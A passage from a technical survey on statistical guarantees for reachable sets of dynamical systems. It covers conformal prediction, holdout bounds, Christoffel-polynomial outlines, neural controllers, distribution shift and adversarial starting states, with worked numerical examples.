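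Tebjou and colleagues tested the method on a reachable set made of four separate squares, using 8,000 training samples and 2,000 calibration samples. Their printed formula maps the starting states to a single square, so it probably contains a misprint. The false-positive rate is the share of unreachable points that the outline includes.

| Order of the polynomial | Bound on missed end states (99% confidence) | False-positive rate |
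|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.2% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| 18 | 0.2% | 7.2% |

With the same 10,000 samples, the 2021 theorem would guarantee only that an order-ten outline misses at most 51 per cent of end states, and it would give no useful bound at order 18. In another experiment, Tebjou and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times with 200 calibration samples. The outline's miss probability exceeded the stated value in six runs, and 99 per cent confidence allows about ten.

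The guarantee holds for any score, so a poor score only makes the set larger. The Local Outlier Factor, which compares local densities, had a false-positive rate of 3.4 per cent on the same squares, while Isolation Forest, another common choice, reached 92.9 per cent. The Christoffel polynomial performed better than the Local Outlier Factor when the training data contained outliers.

Tebjou and colleagues handle outliers in the calibration set by discarding the p highest scores, where p is an upper limit on the number of outliers. If a tenth of 500 calibration samples are outliers, there is 98.9 per cent confidence that the outline misses at most 15 per cent of valid end states. Discarding high scores is risky for systems that jump, because a rare impact can produce the same high score as a faulty sensor, and removing it may exclude a real mode from the reachable set.

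### Testing any set on fresh runs

The holdout method is a simpler alternative. It fits a set in any way, then counts how many fresh runs end outside it. If k of M test runs miss the set, the upper bound on the miss probability, with confidence 1 − δ, is the largest value for which k or fewer misses would still have probability at least δ. For the Duffing oscillator, where one of 46,052 runs missed, the bound is about 0.05 per cent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, about a hundredth of the 5 per cent that the Christoffel theorem guaranteed in advance.

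In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) had only 3,000 runs of this oscillator for fitting and testing. They obtained a bound of 1.8 per cent when they used half the runs for each, and 21.4 per cent when they kept only 100 for testing.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared the holdout method with conformal prediction. The holdout bound was 2.26 per cent with 1,500 test runs and 0.73 per cent with 15,000, while the conformal bounds were 2.80 and 0.84 per cent. They generally recommend the holdout method, or scenario optimisation if the same samples have to determine both the set and its guarantee. Neither study includes a system with impacts. The same bounds would hold for such a system, but the studies provide no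 evidence about how tight the sets would be.

Setting runs aside for testing uses up data that could have improved the fit. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that avoids this. The fitting algorithm starts with only part of the data, then repeatedly adds the runs that the current design handles worst. The fewer runs it needs before it stops, the better the guarantee. The framework applies to controllers as well as reachable sets.

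### Learned controllers

Sampling treats a neural network like any other part of the closed loop, so the network's size and structure do not affect the guarantee. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (2025) applies split conformal prediction to trajectories under a neural controller, with exchangeability as a key assumption. Xu and colleagues supplement the backward reachable sets for their learned tracking controllers with a conformal test of whole runs, each with a random starting state and random disturbances.

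Other methods combine sampling with a model. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), the dynamics are known, but a neural network estimates the state from sensor data. Conformal prediction bounds the network's error, and a reachability tool propagates that bound through the dynamics. According to the paper, a purely statistical method would produce larger sets because it ignores the dynamics.

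*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a learned model of the dynamics to predict the state at each time step under a given controller. Calibration runs determine a margin around each prediction, and the resulting sets allow a separate safety check at each step.

For a system that jumps, the size of this margin depends on how many runs the model gets wrong compared with how many the margin is allowed to miss. Suppose that at one step the real ball has already bounced in 5 per cent of runs while the model's ball is still falling. If the margin may fail in only 1 per cent of runs, it has to cover the 5.4 m/s difference in velocity, so the set becomes very large. If it may fail in 10 per cent, the set can stay small and still satisfy its stated guarantee, even though it leaves out every ball that has bounced early.

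### Later times and different starting states

An outline of end states describes only the instant at which the runs end. The lift that overshoots its floor and then settles would end every run at the right height, even if it had hit the top of the shaft earlier. Separate outlines can be drawn for 50 instants, but if each has a miss probability of 1 per cent, they guarantee only that a run has at least a 50 per cent chance of staying inside all of them.

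It is better to give each run one score, such as its worst value over all time steps, and calibrate that score. The 2025 study by Dietrich and colleagues similarly counts a run as a miss if it leaves the computed tube at any step. For a simple linear system, 138 of 1,500 fresh runs (9.2 per cent) did so, below the bound of 14.4 per cent. A run can still become unsafe between two recorded steps or after the last one. Applying a one-step guarantee repeatedly does not extend the horizon, because the states after the first step no longer follow the distribution the engineer sampled from.

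A change in the starting states has the same effect. Suppose an engineer draws starting states evenly between 0 and 1, and only those above 0.99 lead to a crash. The probability of a crash is 1 per cent. If the starting states are later spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the probability rises to 10 per cent, although neither the system nor the controller has changed. If no starting state becomes more than r times as likely as before, the miss probability grows at most r-fold. To allow for this in advance, the engineer needs a bound r times as small, and therefore roughly r times as many runs.

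Sampling near a suspected guard often reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose that 1 per cent of starting states lie in a strip from which the system comes close to the guard. As calculated earlier, a 1 per cent bound with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ takes 1,375 runs without a violation. Sampling evenly would take about 137,500 runs to get 1,375 starting states in the strip. If the engineer instead draws 1,375 starting states from the strip and another 1,375 from everywhere else, each part gets its own 1 per cent bound. The overall bound remains valid however often the system starts in either part, as long as the distribution within each part stays the same. The engineer has to know roughly where the guard is, and every further part requires another 1,375 runs.

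### Retraining and adversaries

Retraining the controller changes the closed loop, so the old runs no longer come from the system in use. The engineer can recalibrate with new runs, but the total grows with each retraining. If 100 successive controllers each need a 1 per cent bound, and all the bounds should hold together with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, each controller needs 1,833 clean runs, or 183,300 in total. Recalibrating after a change in the environment also takes new runs, and the old guarantee may already be false by the time anyone notices the change.

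On a real machine, these runs must also happen before the new controller has a guarantee, whereas the 2020 method explores only inside a region it has already certified.

No probability bound protects against an adversary who chooses the starting state. In the example with crashes above 0.99, the adversary can start the system at 0.995 and cause a crash every time. A guarantee for every starting state requires further assumptions, and Dietrich and colleagues work out the consequences of the usual one, a Lipschitz constant L. Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a function h, positive where safety fails, is positive with probability at most ε. The largest value of h can still be Lε^(1/d). With L = 1, d = 6 and ε = 1 per cent, this value is 0.46, almost half the radius of the ball. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about a million samples.

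If h jumps, no Lipschitz constant L is valid. However many runs the engineer takes, they can all miss a small region where the violation is as large as the jump.
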